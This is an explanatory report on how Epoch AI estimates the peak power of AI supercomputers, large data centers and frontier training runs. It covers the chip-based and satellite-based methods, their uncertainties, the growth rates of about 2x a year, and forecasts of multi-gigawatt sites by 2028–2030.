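# Epoch AI's estimates of the power demand of AI supercomputers and frontier training runs

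## What Epoch AI measures and how it estimates power

Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute that collects data on which AI models companies release, how much computation they use to train them, and which chips and buildings they use. It also publishes estimates of the maximum power draw of the largest AI computing sites and of the hardware used for the largest training runs (the long computations that produce new models). Companies disclose only a minority of these numbers, so Epoch estimates the rest from chip counts, permits and satellite photographs.

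These estimates are most directly useful to grid planners, because a training site concentrates its load in one place. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* compares the power demand of a one-gigawatt (GW, a billion watts) site to that of around a million US homes. A much smaller site, the Memphis cluster of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, drew 5% of the local utility's peak demand, according to *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) with Epoch AI. Grid connections have become a bottleneck, Ostrovsky (2026) reports in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, and AI companies have turned to on-site gas turbines to get around it.

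Tracking power can also help inform the public. Companies now own most of the leading AI supercomputers and publish little about them, and Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that governments increasingly lack data on the AI infrastructure in their own countries. Power is one of the few properties of a site that an outsider can estimate, because a large load needs substations, generators and cooling equipment, most of which are outdoors.

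### Power, energy and capacity

Power is the rate of energy use, measured in watts. A machine that draws one megawatt (MW, a million watts) for an hour uses one megawatt-hour of energy. Epoch AI's series cover power capacity, the most electrical power a site can draw at full load. Average use is lower. Epoch AI found that machines on the TOP500, a public ranking of supercomputers, used about 65% of their peak power on average while running Linpack, the benchmark used to rank them. A site with 280 MW of capacity would use about 2.5 terawatt-hours in a year at full load, or about 1.6 terawatt-hours at 65% of capacity.

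Comparisons with households tend to blur the distinction between peak and average power. Pilz and colleagues equate xAI's Colossus, the leading AI supercomputer of March 2025, with 250,000 US households. They divide the machine's peak power of 312 MW by the 1.23 kW that a household draws on average over a year. Using the machine's average power instead would give fewer households.

IT power is the part of a site's capacity that supplies the computing hardware (chips, servers, storage and network switches). Facility power is IT power plus cooling and the losses in power conversion. The ratio of facility power to IT power is called power usage effectiveness (PUE), and a PUE of 1.0 would mean no overhead. Operators normally calculate PUE from a year's energy use. For data centers, Epoch AI instead uses "peak PUE", the ratio of facility power capacity to IT power capacity. It expects peak PUE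 to be slightly higher than the annual figure because cooling uses the most power on hot days.

Epoch AI's estimates for supercomputers and training runs include the PUE, so they are for facility power, at least where the institute calculates them itself. Its current ranking of sites, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), uses IT power. Comparing the two directly understates the power of the newer sites by 20 to 40% of their IT power, under the institute's usual assumptions.

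### The supercomputer formula

Pilz and colleagues built the dataset of AI supercomputers that Epoch AI maintains. They count a system of AI chips as an AI supercomputer if it is on one contiguous campus and, when it began operating, had at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at that time. AI chips are processors specialized for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia. The team searched for these systems with automated web searches covering 2019 to early 2025 in 12-day windows. A language model extracted names and chip counts from the more than 20,000 websites these searches returned. After duplicates were removed, people checked the roughly 2,500 remaining candidates. The team also used the TOP500, company announcements and Epoch AI's own records of AI models.

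If the owner of a system has published its power capacity, Epoch AI uses that figure. Otherwise it calculates one:

power capacity = chip TDP × number of chips × system overhead × PUE

TDP, or thermal design power, is the maximum sustained power a chip is designed for, though brief peaks can exceed it. The system overhead covers everything else in the server, such as ordinary processors, memory and networking. Epoch AI sets it at 1.82 for all systems, based on one common server, Nvidia's DGX H100. That server draws up to 10.2 kW, and its eight H100 chips account for 5.6 kW of that (8 × 700 W), so the overhead is 10.2 / 5.6, or 1.82.

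To estimate PUE, Epoch AI takes the US average for each year from a 2024 report on data-center energy use and subtracts 0.29, the advantage the report found for specialized facilities. This gives 1.22 for 2019 and 1.10 for 2025.

Epoch AI treats TOP500 entries differently because the list gives average power draw during the benchmark. Where both average and peak were available, the peak was about 1.5 times the average, so Epoch AI multiplies every TOP500 figure by 1.5. The paper's version then also applies the PUE.

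Colossus shows the formula at work. In March 2025 it held 200,000 Nvidia chips of the H100 family, with a TDP of 700 W each:

- chips alone: 200,000 × 700 W = 140 MW
- with servers: 140 MW × 1.82 = 255 MW
- with cooling and conversion losses: 255 MW × 1.10 = 280 MW

Several Chinese chips and Google's TPU v5p have no public TDP, so the series omits systems that use them and covers Google's own machines poorly.

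### How far to trust the result

Epoch AI checked the formula on the systems for which it had both an owner's figure and a calculated one. It regressed the logarithm of calculated power on the logarithm of reported power and found a correlation of 0.98 and an exponent of 1.009. At that exponent, calculated power rises about 10.2-fold when reported power rises tenfold, so the ratio between them barely changes as systems get bigger. This is good evidence that the formula gets the proportions between systems right, but weaker evidence that it gets the levels right, because the correlation and exponent would be the same if every calculated figure were 20% too high.

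The owners' figures are also an imperfect benchmark. Some cover only IT power and others the whole facility, and Epoch AI assumes that the resulting noise is small compared with the trend. Only 15% of systems in the dataset of Pilz and colleagues had a figure from the owner.

The single overhead of 1.82 is the least certain part of the calculation. Across other systems for which Epoch AI could find data, the overhead ranged from 1.3 to 2.5, with a geometric mean close to the H100 value. A machine with the same chip count and TDP as Colossus would need between 200 and 385 MW, depending on the overhead.

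Epoch AI has also changed its own multipliers. The paper by Pilz and colleagues used 2.03 for system overhead instead of 1.82, and so estimated about 300 MW for Colossus. In December 2025, Epoch AI used three multipliers for a data center with Nvidia's newer GB200 hardware: 1.53 for the server, 1.14 for other IT equipment such as switches between servers, and 1.4 for peak PUE. A month later, it rounded the combined multiplier to 2.5 when it estimated the power needs of all AI chips sold. The four versions give the following estimates when applied to the 140 MW of chips in Colossus.

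| Source of the multiplier | Total multiplier on chip TDP | Colossus |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, supercomputer series | 1.82 × 1.10 = 2.00 | 280 MW |
| Pilz and colleagues | 2.03 × 1.10 = 2.23 | 312 MW |
| Epoch AI, GB200 breakdown | 1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4 = 2.44 | 342 MW |
| Epoch AI, all chips sold | 2.5 | 350 MW |

Nearly all the increase in the totals comes from replacing an average PUE of 1.10 with a peak PUE of 1.4. Server and other IT overhead in the GB200 breakdown multiply to 1.74, a little below the old 1.82. Peak PUE is more suitable for estimating capacity, but 1.4 is a general figure for large data centers, and the other factors in the breakdown describe hardware that Colossus did not have in March 2025. The 350 MW figure is therefore better read as a high estimate than as a correction. EPRI lists a reported capacity of 300 MW for the site with 200,000 chips, which suggests that the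 280 MW estimate is slightly low.

### Data centers from satellite images and permits

For most of the newest sites, nobody outside the company knows the chip count, so Epoch AI starts with evidence about the buildings. Its *Methodology* describes how analysts buy high-resolution satellite images, follow construction on free low-resolution ones, and search local permit databases. Air-quality permits are especially useful because they list the backup diesel generators and the capacity of each. Operators often size these generators to meet the site's peak power demand. This is becoming less common at the largest sites, so the permit figure needs a cross-check.

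Cooling equipment provides one. Nearly all the electricity that enters a computer leaves it as heat, and the units that remove the heat are usually visible around the building or on its roof. From the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, Epoch AI fitted a model that predicts a unit's cooling capacity from its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. Then:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

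facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Epoch AI divides by a cooling overhead because the cooling units also remove heat from power supplies and lighting. By default, it assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 at hyperscalers (the few companies, such as Google and Amazon, that run computing at very large scale) and 1.4 elsewhere, unless evidence about the site points to another value. An IT power of 1,000 MW thus becomes 1,200 or 1,400 MW of facility power.

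One test of the model used a building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska. The satellite image shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and the model predicts 210.5 MW of cooling from them. A permit lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW by the industry's standard factors.

When the chip count is available, Epoch AI multiplies it by the server power per chip and by 1.14 to account for other IT equipment. Epoch AI considers this method more reliable than the cooling model, but chip counts are seldom available. When it had several sources, it could compare the estimates. For the Stargate site that Oracle and OpenAI are developing in Abilene, Texas, six estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

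Given the product specifications, true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's prediction. In practice, the model's results fell between 77% and 118% of the reference values, but Epoch AI had tuned the model partly on those same values, which makes it look more accurate than it is. More cautiously, about 80% of IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 1,000 MW, the true value would be between roughly 710 and 1,400 MW four times out of five.

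Misidentifying the type of cooling equipment can cause a larger error than miscounting fans. When analysts applied the cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they got 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of its size. They later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, so analysts still cannot apply the model to them. The dataset is also incomplete. In early December 2026 it held an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%, so "the largest site" means the largest one that Epoch AI has found.

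### Training runs

A third series attaches a power figure to individual AI models. Its field "training power draw" is, despite the name, a peak value for the hardware and not a measurement of what the run consumed. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives the calculation:

training power draw = PUE × server overhead × power per GPU × number of GPUs

The server overhead is again 1.82, or 1 if the model was trained on a single chip. The PUE follows a different curve from the one for supercomputers. It starts at 1.23 for models published up to 2008 and falls by about 0.8% a year to 1.08 in 2025, in line with Google's disclosures about its own data centers. Epoch AI fills in the field only if it knows the type and number of chips, so models whose developers keep their hardware secret are missing from the series.

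Power estimates can depend heavily on the inputs. For Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, Epoch AI lists 110 MW, while EPRI gives 150 MW. Epoch AI's formula assigns each H100 about 1,376 W (1.08 × 1.82 × 700 W), so 110 MW corresponds to about 80,000 chips. EPRI starts from the site, which held 100,000 H100s at the time and had a peak capacity of around 150 MW, or 1,500 W per chip. With 100,000 chips, Epoch AI's formula would give 138 MW. The chip count therefore accounts for about 28 MW of the 40 MW gap, and the other 12 MW comes from overhead in large clusters that a single server's rating leaves out.

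### From estimates to growth rates

To measure growth, Epoch AI narrowed each dataset to the frontier. For supercomputers, it kept those that ranked among the ten fastest at arithmetic on 16-bit numbers, a format common in AI training, when they began operating. That left 65 systems, 60 of them with a power estimate. For training runs, it kept models that ranked in the top ten by training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) when they were released. That left 45 models.

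It then fits a log-linear regression, a straight line through the logarithm of power against time:

ln(power) = a + b × (time in years)

A constant slope b on this scale is a constant percentage growth on the ordinary one. The growth factor, the number by which power multiplies each year, is g = e^b. Power has doubled after T months when g^(T/12) = 2, and solving for T gives

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln g

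Epoch AI found that the power demand of leading supercomputers grew 1.9x a year, which means it doubled every 13 months. At 2.3x a year, the doubling time is 10 months.

Because the trend line is fitted to ln(power), an overhead that is wrong by the same factor for every system moves the line up or down without changing its slope. The dispute over 2.0 or 2.5 therefore matters a good deal for the estimated power of Colossus but hardly at all for the growth rate, unless true overheads have changed between hardware generations. The confidence intervals around the growth rates reflect the scatter of the points about the line and would not reveal such a change. Small errors in the slope also compound. Over five years, growth of 1.9x a year multiplies power by 25, and growth of 2.3x a year multiplies it by 64.

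## The power of leading AI supercomputers and the largest data centers

### Growth from 2019 to 2025

Pilz and colleagues collected data on 501 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025. Excluding planned, doubtful and duplicate entries left 389. They fitted their trend to the 57 of these that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they began operating. The power requirement of these leading systems grew 2.0x a year (90% confidence interval 1.6x to 2.2x). The highest requirement among top-ten systems rose from 13 MW in January 2019, for Summit, a US government machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, to about 300 MW in March 2025, for Colossus.

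Between Summit and Colossus alone, power demand grew about 1.7x a year. This suggests that Summit was large for its time, so a trend line through all the top-ten systems starts lower and rises faster. Power demand at the top also grew in jumps. The fastest machine in the dataset needed 40 MW in both June 2022 and June 2024, but nine months later the leader needed 300 MW.

Epoch AI found that the power demand of leading AI supercomputers grew 1.9x a year, with a 90% interval of 1.7x to 2.1x, based on 60 systems in a later version of the dataset. That version uses a smaller multiplier for server overhead, which could slightly change the growth rate because it lowers the calculated power figures but not the reported ones. Colossus's estimated power fell by a tenth, for example, while Summit's stayed at 13 MW. But even if every early figure were reported and every recent one calculated, the growth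 factor would fall by only about 0.05.

Most of the gap between 2.0x and 1.9x seems to come from rounding in the original paper. Pilz and colleagues also give a doubling time of 13 months, which is 1.9x a year. The midpoint of their confidence interval, on the logarithmic scale of the regression, is 1.9x. Their forecast of 9 GW for June 2030 also fits the lower rate. Starting from 300 MW in March 2025, power demand would reach 8.7 GW at 1.9x a year and 11.4 GW at 2.0x.

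The power demand of the leading AI supercomputers has grown mainly because they have more chips. The number of chips grew 1.6x a year (90% interval 1.5x to 1.8x), while total power grew 1.9x a year. Power per chip, including each chip's share of servers and cooling, therefore grew about 1.2x a year. On a logarithmic scale, the increase in chips accounts for roughly 70% of the growth in power. Summit had 27,648 chips at about 470 W each, and Colossus had 200,000 at about 1,500 W each.

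In the leading systems, performance per chip rose 1.6x a year, while performance per watt rose only 1.34x. Power per chip therefore grew about 1.2x a year, which matches the figure from the division above.

### What the dataset misses

The supercomputer dataset covers 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance. Pilz and colleagues estimated this range by comparing their chip counts with public reports of how many chips manufacturers had produced and companies had bought. Coverage varies by chip and by company. The dataset includes 20 to 37% of Nvidia's H100 chips but less than 4% of Google's TPUs, and about 43% of Meta's H100s but none of Apple's.

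Omitting small systems does not affect a trend in the top ten, but omitting large ones can, and the dataset has a plausible match for only about half of the 25 largest training runs known in March 2025. If the fraction of large systems missing had stayed the same, the trend line would be too low but have about the right slope. That fraction probably grew, because companies publish less about their machines than governments do, and companies' share of the performance in the dataset rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The true growth rate is therefore more likely to be above the estimate than below it.

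Newer data on whole data centers indicates that the 2025 study by Pilz and colleagues probably missed some of the largest machines of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI now estimates that Project Osmium, a Microsoft site that OpenAI uses, had 95 MW of IT power in June 2023, and that several Google sites had between 65 and 87 MW by April 2024. In the study's data, the leading system in June of both years needed 40 MW. The comparison is imperfect because one site can hold several separate systems. Adding the missing machines would raise the later part of the trend line and make it steeper.

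### Records at single sites since 2024

In the series on whole data centers, a site sets a record when its IT power exceeds that of every earlier site. Axel Campos and Ben Cottier of Epoch AI counted six records between August 2024 and June 2026. In their analysis, published in September 2026, the record grew 2.3x a year (90% interval 1.9x to 2.7x), doubling every ten months. They also listed five expansions or new sites that would set further records by May 2028. The last column below gives the value of their trend line on each date.

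| Date | Site | Owner | IT power (MW) | Ten-month trend (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Papillion | Google | 237 | 210 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | xAI | 278 | 320 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 398 | 430 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 626 | 650 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 910 | 790 |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | xAI | 946 | 960 |
| October 2026 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 1,280 |
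| February 2027 (projected) | Colossus 2 | xAI | 1,531 | 1,710 |
| January 2028 (projected) | Hyperion | Meta | 1,676 | 3,440 |
| March 2028 (projected) | New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,925 | 4,090 |
| May 2028 (projected) | Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft | 2,263 | 4,650 |

The October 2026 expansion of New Carlisle, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, was still a projection in September. By November, Epoch AI counted it as operational and ranked New Carlisle first, at about 1,037 MW of IT power, followed by Colossus 2 at about 946 MW and Stargate Abilene at about 824 MW. Refitting the trend line with this seventh record lowers the estimated growth rate to about 2.2x a year and lengthens the doubling time to about 11 months.

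Six or seven points are a small sample, and two of them come from New Carlisle breaking its own record. Epoch AI also expects an operational date to be within six months of the true one only 80% of the time, and the trend line rises by half in six months. To test the effect of such errors, Campos and Cottier refitted the line 10,000 times with random changes to the dates and power values. 90% of the resulting growth rates fell between 1.5x and 2.9x a year. Random errors in the dates flatten the line on average, so the low end of that range probably overstates the chance of slow growth.

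Computing capacity has grown faster than power. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at one site had risen from the equivalent of 80,000 H100 chips in August 2024 to 760,000 in May 2026, doubling every seven months, or growing 3.3x a year. Capacity can grow faster than power because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt. For the same reason, the site with the most power may not have the most computing capacity. When Meta's Prometheus site took the computing record in May 2026, New Carlisle held the power record but had the equivalent of about 690,000 H100s.

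The seven-month figure is also less certain than the ten-month one. Epoch AI derives most of its capacity estimates from its power estimates, assuming that each site uses the chips its owner most likely bought. Errors in the power estimates therefore carry over, and the assumption about chips adds more. In simulations with random errors, growth in the computing record ranged from 2.3x to 5.1x a year.

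### Why the growth rates differ

The top-ten trend of about 1.9x a year and the single-site record of 2.3x cover different periods. Epoch AI starts the record in mid-2024, when the first data centers from the AI investment boom were finished. Pilz and colleagues' regression gives equal weight to systems from 2019 to 2023, when government laboratories still owned some of the fastest machines and the leading system's power changed little from year to year.

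The top ten are selected by speed, while the record goes to the site with the most power. In January 2019, Tianhe-2, a Chinese machine from 2013, needed 24 MW, almost twice as much as Summit, but Pilz and colleagues left it out of the regression because it was too slow for the top ten. A record based on power would have started at 24 MW and grown more slowly.

The record also depends on one site at a time. It would have looked quite different if Amazon had finished New Carlisle half a year later, whereas a delay at one site would barely change a regression on 57 systems. One series uses IT power and the other uses facility power, but this hardly affects the growth rates.

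All this could make the record grow faster even if the underlying trend had not changed. The two confidence intervals overlap between 1.9x and 2.1x, so steady growth of about 2x a year since 2019 fits both datasets. Growth may have accelerated after 2024, as one would expect from the surge in investment, but there are too few records to be sure.

### Testing the forecast of 9 GW in 2030

Pilz and colleagues started from Colossus, the leading AI supercomputer of March 2025, and applied the growth rates of the top ten. They calculated that, if the trend continued, the leading system of June 2030 would need 9 GW, contain two million chips and cost about $200 billion in hardware. That is 4.5 kW per chip, including its share of the servers and cooling, or three times the figure for Colossus. They described the method as simplistic and the results as rough. Because the projection starts from a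 single machine, every later value is too high if Colossus was well above the top ten's trend line in 2025.

Enough time has passed for a first test of the trend. If power doubles every year from 300 MW in March 2025, it reaches about 950 MW in November 2026 and 2.8 GW in mid-2028. These figures are for facility power, so the table below converts the tracked sites' IT power to facility power using Epoch AI's usual peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other owners. Epoch AI's estimates of IT and facility power per building at Abilene also imply a PUE of 1.4.

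| Site | Date | IT power (MW) | Peak PUE | Facility power (MW) | Yearly doubling from 300 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | November 2026 | 1,037 | 1.2 | 1,240 | 950 |
| Colossus 2 | November 2026 | 946 | 1.4 | 1,320 | 950 |
| Stargate Abilene | November 2026 | 824 | 1.4 | 1,150 | 950 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | mid-2028 (planned) | 2,263 | 1.2 | 2,720 | 2,800 |

The three largest sites in November 2026 were all 20 to 40% above the extrapolation. Colossus 2 moves ahead of New Carlisle only because Epoch AI assumes a higher PUE for owners other than hyperscalers.

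Some of the lead comes from the change in PUE. The 300 MW figure for Colossus includes an average PUE of 1.10, which implies about 273 MW of IT power, close to the 278 MW that Epoch AI now estimates for the same site in February 2025. Doubling 273 MW every year gives about 870 MW of IT power in November 2026. New Carlisle is 20% above that projection and Colossus 2 is 9% above it, while Abilene is 5% below it. An individual estimate can easily be wrong by more than these margins. So far, the largest sites have grown at least about as fast as the 2025 study projected, but there is only modest evidence that they have grown faster.

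The plans for 2028 also fit a yearly doubling. Fairwater Wisconsin, the largest site that Epoch AI tracks, would need about 2.7 GW when Microsoft completes it in the second quarter of that year, just below the 2.8 GW that doubling would give. Counting only IT power, it would fall about 10% short. Fairwater would exceed the 2.4 GW that growth of 1.9x a year would give by mid-2028.

The last two years of the forecast are much harder to test. The largest site would have to grow 1.8x a year for two more years to get from Fairwater's 2.7 GW to 9 GW by June 2030. Epoch AI's 2025 list of planned supercomputers includes a campus in Abu Dhabi that is due to reach 5 GW in 2030, but that date is uncertain, and 5 GW is little more than half of the forecast 9 GW.

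Pilz and colleagues thought a 2 GW system feasible in 2028 but doubted that a company could get 9 GW at one site by 2030. They expected companies to spread training runs over several sites instead. In that case, the largest site could fall far short of 9 GW while the power used by the largest training run kept growing. Epoch AI points out that sites and training runs already don't match one to one, because a company can divide one data center among several uses or connect several campuses into one cluster.

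### Plans for 2028 and the ten-month doubling

The planned data centers would keep up with a yearly doubling in power but fall well short of a doubling every ten months. If the record kept growing at 2.3x a year, it would reach about 4,650 MW of IT power by May 2028, more than twice the 2,263 MW planned for Fairwater Wisconsin. Hyperion and the March 2028 expansion of New Carlisle would also have about half the power that the trend predicts for their dates. All three are below Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for the trend.

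Epoch AI also fitted a line to all eleven past and projected records, with a bend that falls between the measured and projected points. After the bend, growth slows to 1.5x a year, a doubling about every 20 months. This line fits better than a straight one, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. Campos and Cottier still consider this weak evidence of a slowdown because it rests on five projections, all of which would be consistent with the existing trend under the slower growth rates in their simulations.

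Power could grow more slowly without slowing the growth of computing capacity. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected no site to exceed Colossus 2 by much in computing capacity until the second half of 2027. It expected the record to return to its seven-month trend around the start of 2028, with Hyperion and a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, built by the data-center company QTS. Hyperion could therefore match the computing trend with only half the power implied by the ten-month trend, if Meta fills it with the more efficient chips that Epoch AI assumes.

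The projections for 2028 also leave out sites that companies have yet to start building, because Epoch AI includes a planned data center only once construction has begun and the project has a significant chance of completion. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. A site that opens in late 2028 could therefore have been empty land in November 2026, and even one that opens in summer 2028 could have been missing from the data.

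Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026) reports that the capacity of proposed data centers and campuses above 100 MW continued its record expansion in the first half of 2026. Proposals are a poor guide to what companies will build, and even projects under construction can be delayed. In 2025, Epoch AI listed 1.5 GW at Microsoft's Wisconsin site for 2026. By September 2026, it expected the site to reach about 880 MW in February 2027, including 737 MW of IT power, with the rest for cooling and other overhead. The record for 2028 could exceed current projections if companies build sites they have not yet announced, or fall short if projects are delayed.

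## The power of frontier training runs and the forecast for 2030

Epoch AI tracks the largest training runs as a separate series because the size of the largest sites does not show how much power those runs need.

### Growth since 2010

Epoch AI found that the power draw of its 45 frontier models, all released since 2010, grew 2.1x a year (90% interval 1.9x to 2.2x). That is a doubling about every 11 months. Stricter or looser definitions of a frontier model give similar rates:

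| Models included | Number | Growth a year (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Top 5 by training compute at release | 29 | 2.2x (1.9x–2.4x) |
| Top 10 | 45 | 2.0x (1.7x–2.4x) |
| Top 20 | 79 | 2.1x (1.9x–2.4x) |
| All notable models | 175 | 1.8x (1.6x–2.1x) |

The top-ten row is slightly below the headline figure for the same number of models, but both fit a doubling roughly once a year. Growth is slower among all notable models, presumably because they include many small research projects, such as some biology models from 2024 that needed only one chip.

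Training GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI published in May 2020, needed 4.8 MW. GPT-4 needed 19 MW in March 2023, and xAI's Grok 3 needed 110 MW in February 2025. Power grew 1.9x a year from GPT-3 to Grok 3, but the growth was uneven. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B came out 16 months after GPT-4 and needed only 22 MW, while Grok 3 came out seven months later and needed five times as much. More training compute does not always require more power. Google's PaLM used eight times as much compute as GPT-3 but needed only 2 MW.

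The last entry in the published list of frontier runs is a preview of Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, from April 2025, at 43 MW. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* lists work up to September 2026 but still gives the yearly doubling "as of 2025".

For Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, Epoch AI estimated training energy instead of power, and arrived at 310 gigawatt-hours. It multiplied 246 million H100-hours (an H100-hour is one H100 chip running for one hour) by 700 W per chip, a factor of 2.03 to account for other hardware, a PUE of 1.2, and the assumed ratio of average to peak power, three quarters.

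These inputs imply a peak of about 1.7 kW per chip. The run needed about 170 MW for 102 days if xAI used 100,000 chips throughout, or 340 MW for 51 days if it used 200,000. EPRI notes that the number of chips online at the time is unclear, so Grok 4 may have needed about as much power as Grok 3 or twice as much.

### Why power grows more slowly than compute

The training compute of the top ten models has grown about 4.2x a year since 2018, roughly twice the growth factor for power. The difference comes from chips that do more arithmetic per watt and from longer training runs. For a single run:

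training compute = power × energy efficiency × utilization × duration

Utilization is the share of the chips' maximum arithmetic speed that a run achieves, typically 30 to 40%. If it stays constant, the growth factors are related as follows:

power growth = compute growth / (efficiency growth × duration growth)

EPRI works through an example in which compute grows 4x a year, efficiency 1.4x and duration 1.26x:

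4 / (1.4 × 1.26) = 2.27

This is a little above the measured 2.0x to 2.2x. Rising utilization could explain some of the gap. In a separate analysis of training compute, Epoch AI found that utilization rose 1.1x a year among the 22 models with data, though the 90% interval of 1.0x to 1.2x includes no growth. Dividing 2.27 by 1.1 gives 2.06, which is within the measured range.

According to Epoch AI, over the past ten years hardware became 12 times as efficient, a switch to less precise number formats saved another factor of 8, and training runs became 4 times as long. Together these changes cut the power needed for a given amount of compute by a factor of 384, or 1.8x a year. If compute grows 4x a year, it increases about a millionfold in a decade. Dividing that by 384 gives power growth of about 2,700x, or 2.2x a year.

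The two breakdowns agree on the total saving but not on how much each factor contributes. Training duration grew fourfold over ten years in the ten-year breakdown, or 1.15x a year, compared with 1.26x a year in EPRI's example, which would be tenfold over a decade. Hardware and number formats together improved 1.58x a year in the ten-year breakdown and 1.4x in EPRI's example. The total saving is therefore better established than the contribution of each factor. Those contributions matter for forecasts because duration and number formats are both likely to run into limits.

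### How fast energy efficiency improves

Estimates of efficiency growth depend on which chips they cover. The first, second, fourth and fifth rows below come from EPRI, and the third from Pilz and colleagues.

| Hardware | Improvement in computing performance per watt |
|---|---|
| 47 GPUs used for machine learning, 2010–2023 | 26% a year (23–29%) |
| Nine widely used AI chips since 2019 | 40% a year (30–60%) |
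| Leading AI supercomputers, 2019–2025, including cooling | 34% a year (25–43%) |
| Nvidia H100 to B200 | about 60% in two years, or 27% a year |
| Google TPU v5e to TPU v6 | 67% in 13 months |

The 26% estimate is based on more data, but the nine chips are closer to what frontier developers buy. The H100 reaches up to 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per second per watt, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). The B200 does 127% more arithmetic per second than the H100 and draws 1,000 W instead of 700 W, so most of its extra speed comes from efficiency rather than higher power.

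Almost all the improvement in the energy efficiency of whole supercomputers came from newer chips. Cooling and power conversion were already fairly efficient, and Pilz and colleagues estimate that they added less than 5% a year. Because the estimates assume a fixed overhead for the other server and network hardware, they would miss any savings there.

Nvidia's figures for recent chips are far higher. According to Nvidia's *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt*, its Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, produces up to 50 times as much output per megawatt as the H100's generation when running the language model DeepSeek-R1. The next generation, Vera Rubin, is supposed to improve on Blackwell by up to another factor of 10. These figures are for inference, which means running a finished model, and depend on faster memory, faster links between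 chips and a 4-bit number format. Developers already optimize large training runs heavily, so EPRI recommends comparing chips for training by their peak arithmetic performance. By that measure, the B200 is about 1.6 times as efficient as the H100.

New chips reach data centers quickly. Axios reported in 2026, citing the research firm SemiAnalysis, that Nvidia's Blackwell chips had gone from almost nothing in 2024 to about half of all computing power, and that its Rubin chips would account for more than half in 2027.

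Lower-precision formats can add to these gains. When EPRI published its white paper in 2025, most recent models had been trained in 16-bit arithmetic, but the Chinese company DeepSeek had already trained a model partly in 8-bit. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit doubles efficiency in theory, but the gain may be smaller in practice because less precise arithmetic can make training less effective. Developers can also make this gain only once for each format.

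Physical limits on efficiency are further away. EPRI cites an estimate that processors of the current type could become 50 to 1,000 times as efficient. Even the low end would take about 15 years to reach if efficiency improves by 30% a year.

### How long training runs can get

A longer run needs less power because it spreads the same computation over more days and so needs fewer chips. Run lengths have grown 26% a year among notable models since 2010 and about 50% a year among the top ten since 2018, according to EPRI. Epoch AI found that they grew 40% a year (90% interval 30% to 50%) across 38 frontier language models released since 2020. GPT-4 reportedly trained for 90 to 100 days and Grok 3 for perhaps 120. The longest disclosed run among recent large models was Falcon-180B's, which took 180 days.

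Beyond a certain length, a developer would do better to start later. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, modeled a developer with a fixed budget and a deadline. An early start leaves more time for training, but a late start gives access to better hardware. If the amount of computation a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate g, a run that starts at time S and ends at deadline T performs an amount of computation proportional to

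e^(gS) × (T − S)

Setting the derivative with respect to S to zero gives the best length:

T − S = 1/g

With hardware progress alone, the growth rate g was 0.281 a year and the best length for a training run was 3.6 years. Better algorithms are another reason to wait before starting a run, because a developer may have to settle on the training method at the start. Adding their growth rate of 0.541 a year shortened the best length to 1.2 years.

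Epoch AI later updated the inputs to 3x a year for algorithms and 1.35x a year for hardware. This gives g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40 and a limit of 8.6 months, with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. At current rates, frontier runs would reach that limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval of August 2025 to September 2029. Most of the uncertainty comes from algorithms. If they improve only 2x a year, the limit is about 12 months, and if they improve 6x a year, it is less than 6 months.

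In practice, developers seldom have a fixed deadline. Sevilla and colleagues reply that many companies start runs at different times, and that the one whose run is closest to the best length will release the model trained with the most compute. Competition could shorten runs further, since companies have been releasing new models every few months.

### The forecast of 4 to 16 GW

In August 2025, Josh You and David Owen of Epoch AI published a forecast with EPRI that combines these trends. They assumed the following growth each year:

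- training compute: 4.2x, with an interval of 3.6x to 4.9x
- energy efficiency: 33% to 52%
- run duration: 10% to 20%

The lower efficiency figure is the average of 26% and 40%. The higher figure adds a doubling of efficiency from 8-bit training, spread over five years. The duration figures are below the historical rates because the authors expected runs to approach their practical limits. Starting from 100 days, growth of 20% a year gives runs of 249 days after five years, just under the 8.6-month limit. Growth of 26% a year would give 318 days.

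The authors then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each factor and calculates the resulting power growth. The median was 2.6x a year, and 80% of the results fell between 2.2x and 2.9x. The middle values of the three inputs give almost the same answer: 4.2 / (1.42 × 1.15) = 2.6. If runs kept getting 26% longer each year, the same calculation would give 2.3x.

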